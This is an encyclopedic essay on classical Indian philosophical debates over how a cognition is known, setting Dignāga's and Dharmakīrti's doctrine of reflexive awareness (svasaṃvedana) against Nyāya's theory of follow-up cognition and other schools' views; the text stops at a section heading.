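# Indian debates over whether cognition can illuminate itself

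## The question and the schools that disputed it

Philosophers in classical India argued for more than a thousand years over how people are aware of their own cognitions. A cognition (*jñāna*) is a single, short-lived mental event of being aware of something. Suppose a woman sees a blue pot and can then say "I see a blue pot". Her sentence is about both the pot and her seeing of it. The pot, the light and her eyes explain how she became aware of the pot, but not how she became aware of the seeing, which has no colour or shape and cannot itself be seen.

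When a person sees a pot, she can also know that she is seeing it, and Indian philosophers disagreed about how. The Buddhists Dignāga and Dharmakīrti held that the seeing is a single event that is aware of both the pot and itself. They called this reflexive awareness (*svasaṃvedana*). Nyāya, a Hindu school of logic and epistemology, held that the seeing reveals only the pot, and that she knows of the seeing through a follow-up cognition (*anuvyavasāya*), an inner perception that comes just after it and has it as its object. Kumārila, a philosopher of the Mīmāṃsā school, thought that she infers the seeing, because the pot has acquired the feature of being known and some cognition must have given it that feature. Śāntideva, a Buddhist of the Madhyamaka school, rejected Dignāga's answer, arguing that a mind can no more know itself than a blade can cut itself.

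Self-illumination (*svaprakāśa*) is the general view that a cognition needs no other cognition to reveal it. The opposing view, other-illumination (*paraprakāśa*), is that only a distinct cognition can reveal it. The schools did not divide along religious lines. Coseru (2021), in *Whose Consciousness*, groups one branch of Mīmāṃsā, the followers of Prabhākara, with the Buddhists Dignāga and Dharmakīrti, and groups Nyāya and the followers of Kumārila with the Buddhists of the Madhyamaka school. The last grouping has limits, since Nyāya holds that the later cognition that reveals an earlier one belongs to an enduring self, which no Madhyamaka Buddhist would accept.

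Five schools did most of the arguing. Yogācāra, the Buddhist school to which historians usually assign Dignāga and Dharmakīrti, holds that the things we take to be external are appearances in consciousness. Madhyamaka, which goes back to Nāgārjuna, holds that nothing has a nature of its own, minds included. Nyāya is realist about ordinary objects such as pots, universals such as blueness, and selves. Mīmāṃsā interprets and defends the Veda, the oldest Hindu scripture, especially its ritual commands. It split into the followers of Kumārila, called Bhāṭṭas, and those of Prabhākara. Vedānta interprets the Upaniṣads, the speculative texts that close the Veda, and its Advaita branch takes the true self to be a consciousness that shines by its own light. Late in the debate, Śaiva philosophers in Kashmir used the Buddhist idea of reflexive awareness to argue for a permanent self.

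### Cognitions, selves and proofs

A cognition in this literature is closer to a glimpse than to a belief, and it can be false, as when someone mistakes a rope for a snake. Knowledge is a cognition produced in the right way, through a means of knowledge (*pramāṇa*) such as perception or inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology in Classical Indian Philosophy*, the Sanskrit terms are stricter than the English ones. A means of knowledge never yields a falsehood, so the person who "sees" a snake in the rope has had only a semblance of perception. Nyāya counts four means: perception, inference, analogy and testimony. The Buddhist logicians accept only perception and inference, and they also use the word *pramāṇa* for the resulting cognition, because they deny that source and result are distinct. A cognition is brief, but it leaves a trace from which memory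 arises.

The parties disagree about whether the seeing belongs to a self. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Experience and Concepts in Classical Indian Philosophy* sets out the standard account outside Buddhism and Vedānta, on which a perception is a cognition that arises in a self once a sense has met its object. For Nyāya, this self is a lasting substance, and the word "I" in the woman's sentence refers to it. Cognitions are passing qualities of the self, rather as blue is a quality of the pot. Buddhists deny that such a self exists. They hold that a person is a series of momentary physical and mental events, each of which conditions the next, and that nobody owns the series. This makes the question about the pot harder for them. A lasting self could have the seeing and then turn its attention to it. If there is only the series, either the seeing knows itself or some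 other momentary event knows it, and by the time a later event arises, the seeing has gone.

Indian philosophers argued the question in formal proofs. A proof states a thesis, gives a reason, and cites an example in which the reason and the thing to be proved occur together. The stock proof is that there is fire on the mountain because there is smoke, as in a kitchen. Dignāga laid down three tests for a good reason. One must know that the reason is present in the case at hand (this mountain is smoky), that it has occurred at least once together with what one wants to prove (the kitchen), and of no case in which it occurs without it. Mascarello (2025), in *The Buddhist Historical and Doctrinal Background of Svasaṃvedana and Its Pre‑Dignāga Developments*, quotes a proof of reflexive awareness in this style from Vinītadeva, a commentator on Dharmakīrti: minds make themselves known, because their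 nature is to cognize, just as a lamp, whose nature is to shine, needs no second lamp to light it. The proof needs the lamp as its example, so an opponent who shows that lamps do not light themselves leaves it without one.

Authors also customarily set out the opponent's case before answering it. According to Global-Critical Philosophy of Religion's *Udayana’s Concept of the Self and Arguments for its Existence and Persistence*, the Nyāya philosopher Udayana sometimes rewrote a rival position so that it looked stronger. This custom helps historians, who know some of the positions mainly from books by people who rejected them, but a neat statement of a view may be neat because an opponent reworked it.

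### Knowing a cognition, knowing a self, knowing that one knows

"Self-awareness" in English can mean either awareness that seeing is going on or awareness of someone who sees. The *sva* in *svasaṃvedana* is reflexive, like the "itself" in "the door locks itself", and Dignāga, who first used the word in its technical sense, did not believe in selves. Levman (2024), in *Self-reflexivity in Early Buddhism*, nevertheless glosses the term as "the self observing the self", which affects what he thinks the earliest texts rejected.

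The Indian authors were more careful. Hyperlogos' *‘I’-sense*, a short note on the point, lists combinations of views open to them. A believer in selves could hold that we are always directly aware of our cognitions but know the self only by introspection or inference. A Buddhist could hold that a cognition cognizes itself and still leave open, until further inquiry, whether that is evidence for a self. Even someone who identifies the self with cognition needs an additional argument to show that the self lasts, because a cognition's awareness of itself does not show whether it will still exist a moment later.

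A further judgement, "I know that I know", concerns whether the cognition is correct. The woman may be sure that she is having a cognition of a blue pot but doubt that the pot is blue because the light is bad. *The Nyāya School of Indian Philosophy*, in the St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology, gives a parallel case that shows how Nyāya would settle her doubt. A thirsty man sees a liquid, cognizes "this is water", drinks it, finds his thirst gone, and infers that his cognition was valid. Before drinking, he could already have known that he had the cognition.

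Kumārila's school shows that how we know a cognition has occurred and how we know it is correct are separate questions. It holds that we learn of a cognition's occurrence only by inference, which is other-illumination, yet a true cognition's correctness becomes known along with its occurrence and needs no outside check. The same distinction applies to regress arguments. Nāgārjuna objected that if every means of knowledge needs another to justify it, the justification never ends. A philosopher could stop this regress of justification without explaining how we know that we have seen a pot.

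The parties disagree about what the woman's seeing already contained before she spoke, so her sentence does not decide between them either. Putting a seeing into words takes concepts and a little time. Dignāga, who holds that perception is free of concepts, would therefore place the words after the seeing, just as Nyāya does. Coseru describes the gap as one between seeing blue and being aware that blue is seen.

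### Authors and dates

Few of these authors can be dated from evidence outside their own books, so historians rely mostly on who quotes whom. The Buddhist dates below mainly follow Coseru and Mascarello, who adopts the historian Zhihua Yao's chronology. An asterisk marks a date that scholars dispute by about a century.

| Author | Date (CE) | School | On how a cognition is known |
|---|---|---|---|
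| Nāgārjuna | c. 150–250 | Madhyamaka | Attacks means of knowledge and the self-lighting lamp |
| Vātsyāyana | 4th century* (some say 5th) | Nyāya | By a further cognition |
| Harivarman | c. 310–390 | Sautrāntika (Buddhist) | By a later cognition, with exceptions |
| Dignāga | c. 480–540 | Yogācāra | By itself |
| Uddyotakara | 6th century | Nyāya | By a further cognition |
| Dharmakīrti | c. 600–660* (some say 6th century) | Yogācāra | By itself |
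| Candrakīrti | c. 600–650 | Madhyamaka | Rejects reflexive awareness |
| Kumārila | 7th century | Mīmāṃsā | By inference |
| Prabhākara | 7th century | Mīmāṃsā | By itself |
| Śāntideva | 8th century | Madhyamaka | Rejects reflexive awareness |
| Śaṅkara | 8th century | Advaita Vedānta | Consciousness shines by itself |
| Śāntarakṣita | 8th century | Yogācāra-Madhyamaka | By itself |
| Utpaladeva | 10th century | Kashmir Śaiva | By itself, within a lasting self |
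| Udayana | 10th–11th century | Nyāya | By a further cognition |
| Śrīharṣa | 12th century* (some say 11th) | Advaita Vedānta | Consciousness shines by itself |
| Gaṅgeśa | 14th century | Nyāya | By a further cognition |

### The dispute before Dignāga

The earliest Buddhist discourses, preserved in Pāli, do not contain the word *svasaṃvedana*, and Levman argues that they also reject the idea. He cites a discourse that lists "I perceive self with self" among six wrong views, and another in which the disciple Sāriputta passes through nine stages of meditative absorption without ever thinking that he has entered one. In a third, the Buddha denies that anyone can know everything at once. The word's absence is good evidence that nobody had yet formulated the doctrine, but the passages are weaker evidence that anybody had rejected it. The wrong view and the thought Sāriputta never has both concern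 an "I", and a follower of Dignāga could accept everything the two discourses teach about that. The denial of all-at-once omniscience comes closer to rejecting the doctrine, because it removes what later became the main motive for saying that a mind knows itself, but someone could deny such omniscience and still hold that a mind knows itself.

The *Kathāvatthu* records an open argument over the question. Tradition dates this manual of disputed points to the third or second century BC. It belongs to the Theravāda, the school that preserved the Pāli texts. The opponents here are the Andhakas, a southern branch of a rival school, the Mahāsāṃghikas. The Theravādin asks whether one cuts a sword with that same sword, or sews a needle with that same needle. The sword image was therefore already old when Śāntideva used it.

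The Andhakas' own claim is less clear. Levman reads them as saying that one knows the present and, by that same knowledge, knows the knowledge itself. Mascarello, following Yao, reads them as saying that each moment of awareness knows the one before it. The objection that a sword cannot cut itself applies only to the first reading, since one sword can cut another. So either Levman's reading is right or the Theravādin was answering a view the Andhakas did not hold.

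According to their opponents, the main body of the Mahāsāṃghikas held that awareness can apprehend itself. The *Mahāvibhāṣā*, a vast compendium of the Sarvāstivāda school, reports their argument that apprehending is the nature of awareness, so awareness can apprehend itself as well as other things, like a lamp that lights itself and its surroundings. They had a theological reason for this view, since they taught that the Buddha knows all things in a single moment. If that act of knowing did not know itself, there would be one thing the Buddha did not know. It is harder to establish whether they meant this of every mind. A second report, by Vasumitra, survives only in Tibetan and Chinese translations, and Mascarello finds two readings possible. Either all minds know their own nature, or people who have reached the first stage of the path to liberation can recognize that they have reached it.

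The Sarvāstivādins accepted that the Buddha's awareness could not know everything in a single moment, but held that the next moment of awareness knew what the first had missed. Their *Jñānaprasthāna*, which Chih-chiang Hu dates to the first century BC, excludes three things from what an all-knowing awareness knows: itself, the mental factors that accompany it, and the things that arise together with it, such as the sense organs. Vasubandhu, who wrote the best-known digest of the school's doctrines, compared the Buddha's omniscience to a fire, which can burn everything but does so by working through the fuel. Because the school also believed that past things exist as fully as present ones, it could treat the awareness that had just passed as a real object. It could still call this a mind's knowledge of itself because both moments belong to one mental series. Yao calls this model reflective,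 in contrast to the reflexive model of the Mahāsāṃghikas. It resembles Nyāya's account of follow-up cognition but does not include a self.

The Sarvāstivādins denied on causal grounds that an awareness can know itself. To do so, it would have to stand in a causal relation to itself, but a cause differs from its effect, and nothing differs from itself. The *Mahāvibhāṣā* also illustrates the point with a fingertip that cannot touch itself and a strong man who cannot carry himself, but it warns against contesting scripture with everyday similes, so the causal argument is the main one. That argument has force, but it depends on the premise that knowing something always means being caused by it, which a defender of reflexive awareness will reject.

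Vasumitra of Gandhāra, whose date is uncertain (Coseru puts him around AD 100), raised two further objections. He argued that if awareness knew itself, one could no longer tell the knower from the known. He also argued that a wrong view that knew itself would know itself to be wrong, and would therefore be a right view. Mascarello answers the second objection well by pointing out that a person can be aware of holding a belief without being aware that it is false. Vasumitra had confused knowing a cognition with knowing whether it is correct.

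In the fourth century Harivarman shifted the discussion from the Buddha's omniscience to ordinary minds. He held that different objects require different minds, which arise one after another, so the mind that knows a pot is not the mind that knows this knowing. He also explained the lamp differently. It drives away the dark, a visual awareness arises, and this awareness then sees both the lamp and the jar beside it. Coseru nonetheless credits him with the first proofs that a mind can know itself in a single event. In a passage that supports this reading, a meditator looks for his mind in the past and the future, finds it in neither, and concludes that the present mind has itself as its object. But Harivarman allowed such talk only as conventional truth and denied it at the ultimate level, so Mascarello's reading of him as a believer in successive minds is safer.

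Neither Dignāga nor Dharmakīrti named a Mahāsāṃghika source. Yao still suspects Mahāsāṃghika influence, because Dharmakīrti's one-line statement of the doctrine, that every mind and mental factor is aware of itself, so closely resembles the wording in the *Mahāvibhāṣā*. Dignāga, however, took up reflexive awareness in a completely different setting, a theory of perception, where it had to hold for anyone who sees a blue pot.

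## Dignāga and Dharmakīrti: every cognition is aware of itself

Dignāga set out his theory of perception in the first chapter of the *Pramāṇasamuccaya* ("Compendium of the Means of Knowledge"), a work in terse verses with his own prose commentary. He discusses reflexive awareness in parts of verses 1.6 to 1.12. Scholars disagree about much of this passage, partly because the Sanskrit original is lost. Until 2005 they worked from two Tibetan translations that often diverge and from scattered Sanskrit quotations. That year Ernst Steinkellner and two colleagues published the first chapter of a Sanskrit commentary by Jinendrabuddhi, who wrote around the eighth century and quoted Dignāga so heavily that Steinkellner could attempt to reconstruct the original. Kellner (2010), in *Self-Awareness (svasaṃvedana) in Dignāga’s Pramāṇasamuccaya and -vṛtti*, reread the verses using this commentary. She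 warns that Jinendrabuddhi relied on Dharmakīrti, so anyone who uses him to explain Dignāga may attribute Dharmakīrti's ideas to Dignāga.

### Why reflexive awareness is a kind of perception

Dignāga defines perception as cognition free of conceptual construction. When the woman sees the blue pot, her seeing presents the colour without yet classing it as blue or the thing as a pot. The definition does not mention the senses, so it allows for perceptions that do not come through them. In verse 1.6 Dignāga includes the awareness of desire and similar states, which in the Tibetan versions include anger, pleasure and pain. If the woman wants the pot, she is aware of her desire without seeing or hearing it and without having to put it into words. Because this awareness is non-conceptual and independent of the senses, Dignāga classes it as mental perception.

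In verse 1.7 Dignāga extends the claim to conceptual thought, which looks like a contradiction. The thought "that is a pot" classifies something, so it cannot be a perception of the pot. Dignāga replies that the thought is conceptual only with regard to the pot. The thinker's awareness of having the thought does not classify the thought as anything. Dharmakīrti later gave a reason, in a verse that Watson translates in *Bhaṭṭa Rāmakaṇṭha’s Elaboration of Self-Awareness (svasaṃvedana)* (2010). He says that a cognition is conceptual towards whatever it grasps as the meaning of a word. The thought's own nature is not the meaning of a word, so the thought is perceptual towards itself. This explains how awareness of a thought could be free of concepts, but it assumes that the thought is aware of itself.

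Prajñākaragupta, one of Dharmakīrti's commentators, wrote that every cognition is correct about its own nature and can be wrong only about its object. A man who takes a rope for a snake is wrong about the rope, but his cognition is still correct about itself. He can still be wrong if he later says "I wasn't frightened", because that is a conceptual judgement about his state. Claus Oetke made the underlying point to Watson that even if every cognition perceives itself, not everything a cognition grasps about itself has to be a perception.

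Scholars still dispute where reflexive awareness belongs among the kinds of perception. Mascarello (2025), in *Self-Awareness in Tibetan Buddhism*, reviews the two camps. Masatoshi Nagatomi, Eli Franco and Masaaki Hattori, who translated the chapter into English, place it within mental perception, as a kind or an aspect of it. Alex Wayman and Zhihua Yao make it a separate type. Yao points to Dignāga's earlier *Nyāyamukha*, which survives only in Chinese and lists reflexive awareness separately. Franco relies on a Sanskrit fragment of Dignāga's commentary that contains the word "mental", which is missing from the Tibetan versions. He suspects that somebody deleted the word to bring Dignāga into line with Dharmakīrti, who counted four types. Franco also suggests that Dignāga was not trying to list types, and Kellner agrees.

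Yao concludes from the classification that only mental consciousness is aware of itself and that sense perception, taken alone, is not. If so, the woman's seeing would not reveal itself, and Dignāga would have no direct answer to how she knows that she sees. Franco rejects this restriction, and the later verses count against it. Verse 1.11 and its commentary use the cognition of a thing such as a colour as their example, and the discussion of means and result in 1.8 to 1.10 is mainly about sense perception.

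### Two appearances in one cognition

The doctrine depends on Dignāga's claim that every cognition arises with a twofold appearance. One is the object-appearance, which in the woman's case is the blue pot as it looks to her. The other is the cognition's own appearance, through which it presents itself as a seeing of the pot. In verse 1.10 he calls this the apprehending aspect.

Dignāga took the idea from Yogācāra, whose earlier authors taught that the division of experience into subject and object is a false appearance that people must overcome to reach liberation. Kellner distinguishes two senses of "appear" in Dignāga. In "the stick in the water appears bent", the word implies that the stick is straight. In "the wall appears white to me", it may only describe how the wall looks. Dignāga uses the first sense in verse 1.10, where he denies that the aspects of a cognition are ultimately separate,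 and the second in verse 1.11, where he argues that a cognition really does have both appearances.

His main argument starts from the difference between cognizing an object and cognizing that cognition. Let C1 be the woman's seeing of the blue pot, and let C2 be a later cognition of C1, such as her memory of seeing the pot. Kellner reconstructs what would follow if a cognition had only one of the two appearances.

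Suppose a cognition had only the form of its object. C1 would then consist only of the form of the blue pot. C2, which has C1 as its object, would take on that same form. C1 and C2 would have the same content, and remembering the seeing would be no different from seeing the pot again.

Now suppose that a cognition had only its own form. C1 and C2 would both be bare cognition with no pot in them, so nothing in their content would tell them apart. Nothing would distinguish seeing blue from seeing yellow either.

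If each cognition has both appearances, C1 presents the pot and itself, while C2 presents C1, with the pot included in it, and also itself. A memory of C2 would contain one more layer. Kumārila, who rejected the theory, said that forms accumulate under it.

Ganeri (1999), in *Self-Intimation, Memory and Personal Identity*, illustrates the argument with a photograph of a photograph. If a picture of a chair is over-exposed, a second print of it will be over-exposed too, but a photograph of the picture may be perfectly exposed and show an over-exposed picture. It will also show the chair, because the picture it shows is a picture of a chair. In the same way, C2 has the seeing as its object and, through the seeing, still presents the pot. Ganeri concludes that the first cognition's own appearance becomes the second cognition's object-appearance.

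He adds that the own appearance is not what philosophers now call the feel of an experience. Attending only to how an experience feels does not reveal what the experience is of, whereas C2 must include the information that C1 was about a pot. His comparison is weakest on this point, since no one can learn from a picture's over-exposure that it shows a chair. The own appearance of a seeing is closer to the fact that the picture shows a chair than to the picture's exposure.

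Kellner and Ganeri disagree about what C2 is. Ganeri says it can be any thought about one's own thought, such as noticing that one is hungry or realizing in a dream that one is dreaming. Kellner takes it to be memory, because Dignāga goes on to reject the view that a second cognition is needed to reveal the first. The argument has the same structure either way.

The argument is less effective against Dignāga's actual opponents than it first appears. Jinendrabuddhi has an objector remark that nobody held that a cognition has only the form of its object. Nyāya and Mīmāṃsā held that a cognition has no object-form at all, because the blue belongs to the pot and stays there. These realists can say that C1 and C2 differ because C1 is about a pot and C2 is about a seeing, just as two otherwise identical arrows can have different targets. To rule this out, Dignāga has to assume, as the realists do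 not, that what a cognition is about must appear within the cognition. Ganeri confirms that Dignāga does assume this, since he takes a thought about a chair to be intrinsically of a chair, whether or not any suitable chair exists.

Dignāga has a separate argument for the object-appearance. The woman can recall a pot that she saw a year ago and that has since been broken. She can no longer perceive the pot, yet it appears in her recollection. Dignāga thinks this is possible only if her original seeing already contained the pot's form. Devendrabuddhi, an early commentator on Dharmakīrti, gives the rival explanation that the pot caused the seeing and she later recalls it as the cause. Dharmakīrti replies that the light in the room and the preceding moment of consciousness also helped to cause the seeing, but she recalls only the pot. This reply shows that causation alone cannot explain why she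 recalls the pot, but a realist could still say that only the pot was the object of the seeing, and that the trace left by the seeing preserves this fact without preserving an image.

Both arguments concern what a cognition contains, and neither shows that a cognition is aware of itself. A Nyāya philosopher could accept that the woman's seeing has some character of its own but hold that she becomes aware of it only through a follow-up cognition. Dignāga therefore argues that she could not remember her seeing unless she had experienced it, and that explaining this experience by a separate cognition would lead to a regress.

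### Object, means and result in one event

Verses 1.8 to 1.10 place reflexive awareness within an older debate about what a means of knowledge is. Sanskrit grammarians defined an instrument as the most effective factor in bringing about an action. The stock example was an axe, which is distinct from the felling of a tree. Philosophers of Nyāya and its sister school Vaiśeṣika analysed perception in the same way. Some took the contact between eye and pot as the means, and the understanding of the pot as the result.

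Dignāga objects that contact does not explain why a perception has the particular object it has. The eye is in contact with the whole pot, but the woman sees only some aspects of it. A later commentator adds that people see colours and shapes, not a mass of atoms. Jinendrabuddhi makes a similar point about the sense organs. The eyes, whether keen or dull, help to cause every visual cognition, so they cannot explain why one is of blue and another of yellow. Something in the cognitions themselves must distinguish the two, and Dignāga identifies it as the object-appearance.

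The means of knowledge is therefore a feature of the cognition that others call its result. The object-appearance does not produce an awareness of the pot in a separate step, because a cognition with that appearance already is the woman's awareness of the pot. Dignāga says that people call the cognition a means because it seems to perform an act of grasping. He compares this with how people say that an effect resembling its cause takes on the cause's form, although the effect has done nothing except come into being. Likewise, a cognition arises resembling its object, but nothing in it grasps anything. This matters for Śāntideva's comparison with the blade, because cutting is an action and Dignāga holds that cognizing is not.

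The three verses assign the roles of object, means and result differently, depending on what the cognition is supposed to know.

| Verse | Object | Means | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | The external pot | The cognition, as bearing the pot's form | Awareness of the pot |
| 1.9 | The external pot | The object-appearance | Reflexive awareness |
| 1.10 | The object-appearance | The apprehending aspect | Reflexive awareness |

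In the last row, nothing outside the cognition has a role. The blue-pot appearance is what the woman knows, the apprehending aspect is the means by which she knows it, and reflexive awareness is the knowing that results. Dignāga adds that all three are the same event described in different ways. Similarly, a single curve is convex when described from one side and concave when described from the other.

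The claim that reflexive awareness is the result is harder to understand when the object is an external pot. Dignāga's reason is that people determine an object as desired or undesired in conformity with their reflexive awareness. Dharmakīrti makes explicit that this varies from person to person. The same pot may please one woman and repel another, and each determines the pot as it appears to her.

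Verse 1.9 introduces the new result with the word "or", and interpreters disagree about its significance. Hattori, followed by Takashi Iwata and Kei Kataoka, thinks that the prose explaining the first half of the verse presents the idealist view, on which objects are internal to the mind, and that the second half returns to external things. Kellner instead follows Jinendrabuddhi, who explains a difficult word in the prose by a Sanskrit idiom of the type "he eats everything, right down to the grass". Dignāga would then be speaking of everything a person can know, from mental states right down to their objects, and the "or" would widen the subject from external objects to known objects of every sort, including desires and pains. Reflexive awareness can be the result in all these cases because it gives access to how each thing appears to the person.

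Kataoka considers Jinendrabuddhi's explanation unnatural. Because the next clause begins "when, on the other hand, only the external object is to be known", he infers that the preceding clause must have been about an internal object. Kellner answers that if Dignāga had meant an internal object, he could have written "object-appearance", his term for it in 1.10, instead of a cumbersome phrase about cognition together with its object. Her reading also makes the verse and commentary agree, so nobody needs to suppose that Dignāga changed his mind between writing them. But her reading depends on a commentator's analysis of one compound word, and she concedes that the passage may be too brief to settle the question.

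### What a cognition is aware of when it is aware of itself

There are two ways to understand the claim that every cognition is aware of itself. Kellner takes the distinction from Paul Williams, who found it in a Tibetan commentary on Śāntideva. In what she calls intentional self-awareness, the apprehending aspect of a cognition is aware of the object-appearance, and this counts as self-awareness because the appearance belongs to the same cognition. On the other reading, for which Williams reserves the term "reflexive awareness", the cognition as a whole is aware of itself, without one part having another part as its object. Williams associates this kind with Śāntarakṣita, who used it to distinguish minds from insentient things.

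If the doctrine is only about intentional self-awareness, it means that the woman is aware of a blue-pot appearance in her mind, but it leaves open whether she is aware of seeing. Only the second reading explains how she can go on to report "I see a blue pot".

Kellner thinks verses 1.8 to 1.10 give little support to the intentional self-awareness that most earlier interpreters found there. The best evidence for their reading is 1.10, where the apprehending aspect is the means of knowing the object-appearance. But the commentary on 1.9 refers to the reflexive awareness of a cognition that has both appearances, which probably means awareness of both. And when Dignāga later argues that a cognition is aware of itself, his evidence is that people remember their cognitions as well as the objects. If his main concern had been the mind's access to its own images, one would expect a proof about images.

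Kellner does not think that Dignāga simply held the other view. Śāntarakṣita treats reflexive awareness as what makes a cognition a cognition, whereas Dignāga introduces it to explain particular facts, such as memory and the awareness of one's feelings. For Dignāga, it is immediate, non-conceptual access to how mental content presents itself. Kellner suggests that Williams's two kinds of reflexive awareness came from later attempts to work out how the parts of Dignāga's account fit together.

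Arnold (2010), in *Self-Awareness (svasaṃvitti) and Related Doctrines of Buddhists Following Dignāga*, examines the dispute by contrasting perceptual and constitutive accounts of self-knowledge. On a perceptual account, a person is aware of her seeing much as she is aware of a tree, except that the object is her own mental state and she cannot be wrong about it. Arnold's modern example is Franz Brentano, the nineteenth-century philosopher who held that only inner perception is perception in the strict sense, because only inner perception is certain. Such an account can make self-awareness the foundation of all other knowledge.

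On a constitutive account, an act of seeing of which the subject was unaware would not be an act of seeing. Self-awareness therefore adds no information and is not a second cognition directed at the first. Arnold compares this account to Immanuel Kant's claim that it must be possible for "I think" to accompany all my representations. Kant treats this as a condition for having experience, not as something people discover by introspection.

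The two accounts lead to different translations of the same Sanskrit phrase in the commentary on 1.9. "The self-awareness of that cognition" can mean that somebody or something is aware of the cognition, as in "the fear of spiders". It can also mean that the cognition has self-awareness, as in "the fear of a child". Hattori translates it in the first way, which suits a perceptual account, but Arnold now reads it in the second. On his reading, Dignāga says that a cognition has self-awareness whatever its content, because anything a person knows, she knows from her own point of view.

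Dignāga calls reflexive awareness a perception, which creates a difficulty for Arnold. The philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, from whom Arnold borrows the contrast, insists that one must choose between the perceptual and constitutive views. Perception has objects that exist independently of it, since a tree can stand in the garden without anyone seeing it. On the constitutive view, a mental state does not exist independently of its subject's awareness of it. Arnold replies on behalf of the Buddhists that Bilgrami assumes the tree exists independently, which they question. If even perceptual objects are available only as contents of awareness, then perceiving something and being constitutively aware of it need not exclude each other.

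That reply works only for someone already inclined towards idealism. A follower of Dignāga who believes in external pots would still have to choose, and Arnold himself allows that the Buddhist account may contain a fundamental tension. Kellner's reading avoids the problem with fewer assumptions. If "perception" means only non-conceptual awareness, as in Dignāga's definition, then calling reflexive awareness a perception does not imply that it has an independent object.

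Kellner also rejects a stronger claim from Arnold's earlier work, that verses 1.8 to 1.10 present self-awareness as the only real means of knowledge because nobody can doubt it. She argues that the verses concern what ties a perception to its object and do not rank sources of knowledge by certainty. Arnold has withdrawn the translation of one sentence he had relied on, but maintains that it is fair to ask what Dignāga's words commit him to. Kellner has the better case about the passage itself, because it never mentions doubt.

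Present-day defenders divide along similar lines. Finnigan (2018), in *Is Consciousness Reflexively Self-Aware?*, sorts their claims by how much self-awareness adds to an experience. Matthew MacKenzie holds that an object always appears *for* a subject, though he no longer thinks the experience must also present itself as the subject's own. Christian Coseru thinks it does, and that it also presents a point of view. Others hold that a person who sees something is also aware of seeing it, as opposed to remembering or wanting it. In the weakest version Finnigan identifies, sometimes attributed to Dignāga, a cognition is "self-aware" merely because it is aware of its own content.

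The deflated version, in which a cognition's awareness of itself is only awareness of the pot-appearance, is hard to deny once one accepts that cognitions have inner content. But it leaves out much of what Dignāga argued for, because he needed a second appearance to distinguish remembering seeing a pot from seeing it again.

Whatever Dignāga intended, Watson finds both kinds of self-awareness in Dharmakīrti. In one verse, Dharmakīrti explains that the apprehending aspect cannot be the means of knowing an external pot, because it is directed at nothing beyond the cognition. This is intentional self-awareness, in which one aspect has the other as its object. In another verse, he says that a conceptual thought perceives its own nature. Here the thought is aware of itself as a thought, and Dharmakīrti explicitly leaves out its object-aspect, the meaning of a word.

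### Dharmakīrti and the step to idealism

Dharmakīrti devoted 239 verses of his main work, the *Pramāṇavārttika*, to Dignāga's verses 1.8 to 1.12. Dharmakīrti's one-line statement of the doctrine allows no exceptions. Dignāga probably meant it to hold universally too, but his proof from memory covers only cognitions that somebody can remember.

The largest change concerns external objects. In the *Pramāṇasamuccaya* Dignāga leaves open whether they exist, and he sets out the roles of means and result once for people who accept them and once for people who do not. His arguments for the twofold appearance are also neutral, since an object-appearance could represent a real pot. In a shorter work, the *Ālambanaparīkṣā* ("Examination of the Object"), he does argue that the object of a cognition lies within it, but he does not use that conclusion as a premise when he argues for reflexive awareness.

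Dharmakīrti explains verse 1.9 first from the idealist's point of view and then from the realist's. Kellner notices that Dharmakīrti drops one of Dignāga's words, which changes "when the object is cognition together with its object" to "when a cognition bears an object". The altered clause fits idealism much better than the original.

He then asks what causes an object-appearance. Everyone agrees that the pot seems to be outside the mind. A cognition of blue also occurs at some times and not at others, so something must cause it. The cause could be an external object or a latent disposition (*vāsanā*), a tendency within the mental series that produces the appearance when it matures. Manorathanandin, another commentator on Dharmakīrti, says that either explanation accounts for the facts. Observation can't decide between them, because nobody can apprehend the external cause apart from any awareness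 of it. Dharmakīrti strengthens the case with necessary co-apprehension, the premise that blue and the awareness of blue are always apprehended together.

The doctrine of reflexive awareness supports this argument. Sautrāntika, a Buddhist school that accepts external objects, already held that a cognition bears the form of the thing that caused it. A Sautrāntika philosopher might add that the woman is directly aware only of this form, within her own cognition. The external pot would then be only the supposed cause of the form, and an idealist could ask why it is needed. Arnold calls the view they would share "epistemic idealism", the view that people are immediately acquainted only with mental things. He argues that a Sautrāntika who accepts it has conceded everything the idealist wants to say about knowledge.

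The Sautrāntika can accept that the woman can know the pot only as it appears to her without accepting that there is no pot when nobody is aware of it, because the first claim does not entail the second. Arnold notes that the strength of the Buddhist conclusion depends on which of these claims it is meant to support. The appeal to latent dispositions does not establish the second claim either, because it shows only that another explanation is available. The Sautrāntika can reply that an external pot better explains why several people in the same room see a pot at the same moment, and the idealist then has to explain how their separate mental series come to match.

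A philosopher can also accept reflexive awareness without accepting inner forms. The followers of Prabhākara held that a cognition reveals itself, but as realists they took the blue a person sees to belong to the pot. According to Watson, Rāmakaṇṭha, a tenth-century Śaiva philosopher from Kashmir, went further: he adopted the Buddhist idea of reflexive awareness and used it to argue against the Buddhist view that the forms people perceive belong to consciousness. The premise that leads towards idealism is therefore the claim that the object-appearance lies inside the cognition, not the claim that the cognition is aware of itself.

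## Nyāya: a cognition is known by a further cognition

Nyāya rejects both of Dignāga's claims about the woman's seeing. It holds that her seeing is formless, with no appearance of the pot inside it, and that it is not aware of itself. A seeing of blue differs from a seeing of yellow only in what it is about, as *There is Something Wrong with Raw Perception, After All* explains in a study of the sixteenth-century critic Vyāsatīrtha. Since the woman's seeing is not aware of itself, according to Nyāya she finds out that it has occurred by perceiving it just afterwards, much as she perceived the pot.

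The Sanskrit name for this later perception, *anuvyavasāya*, joins *anu* ("after") to *vyavasāya* ("definite cognition"). In an essay translated by Shaw (1996) in *Cognition of Cognition Part I*, the Bengali scholar Visvabandhu Tarkatīrtha concludes that a follow-up cognition is a mental perception whose object is a cognition. If the woman sees a pot and then a cloth, her seeing of the cloth doesn't qualify, because it comes after her seeing of the pot but isn't about it. The inner perception of a pain doesn't qualify either, because a pain is not a cognition. The earlier cognition can be a perception, an inference or even a doubt. For example, someone who wonders whether the shape ahead is a tree stump or a man can know that she is wondering.

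### From the pot to "I see a blue pot"

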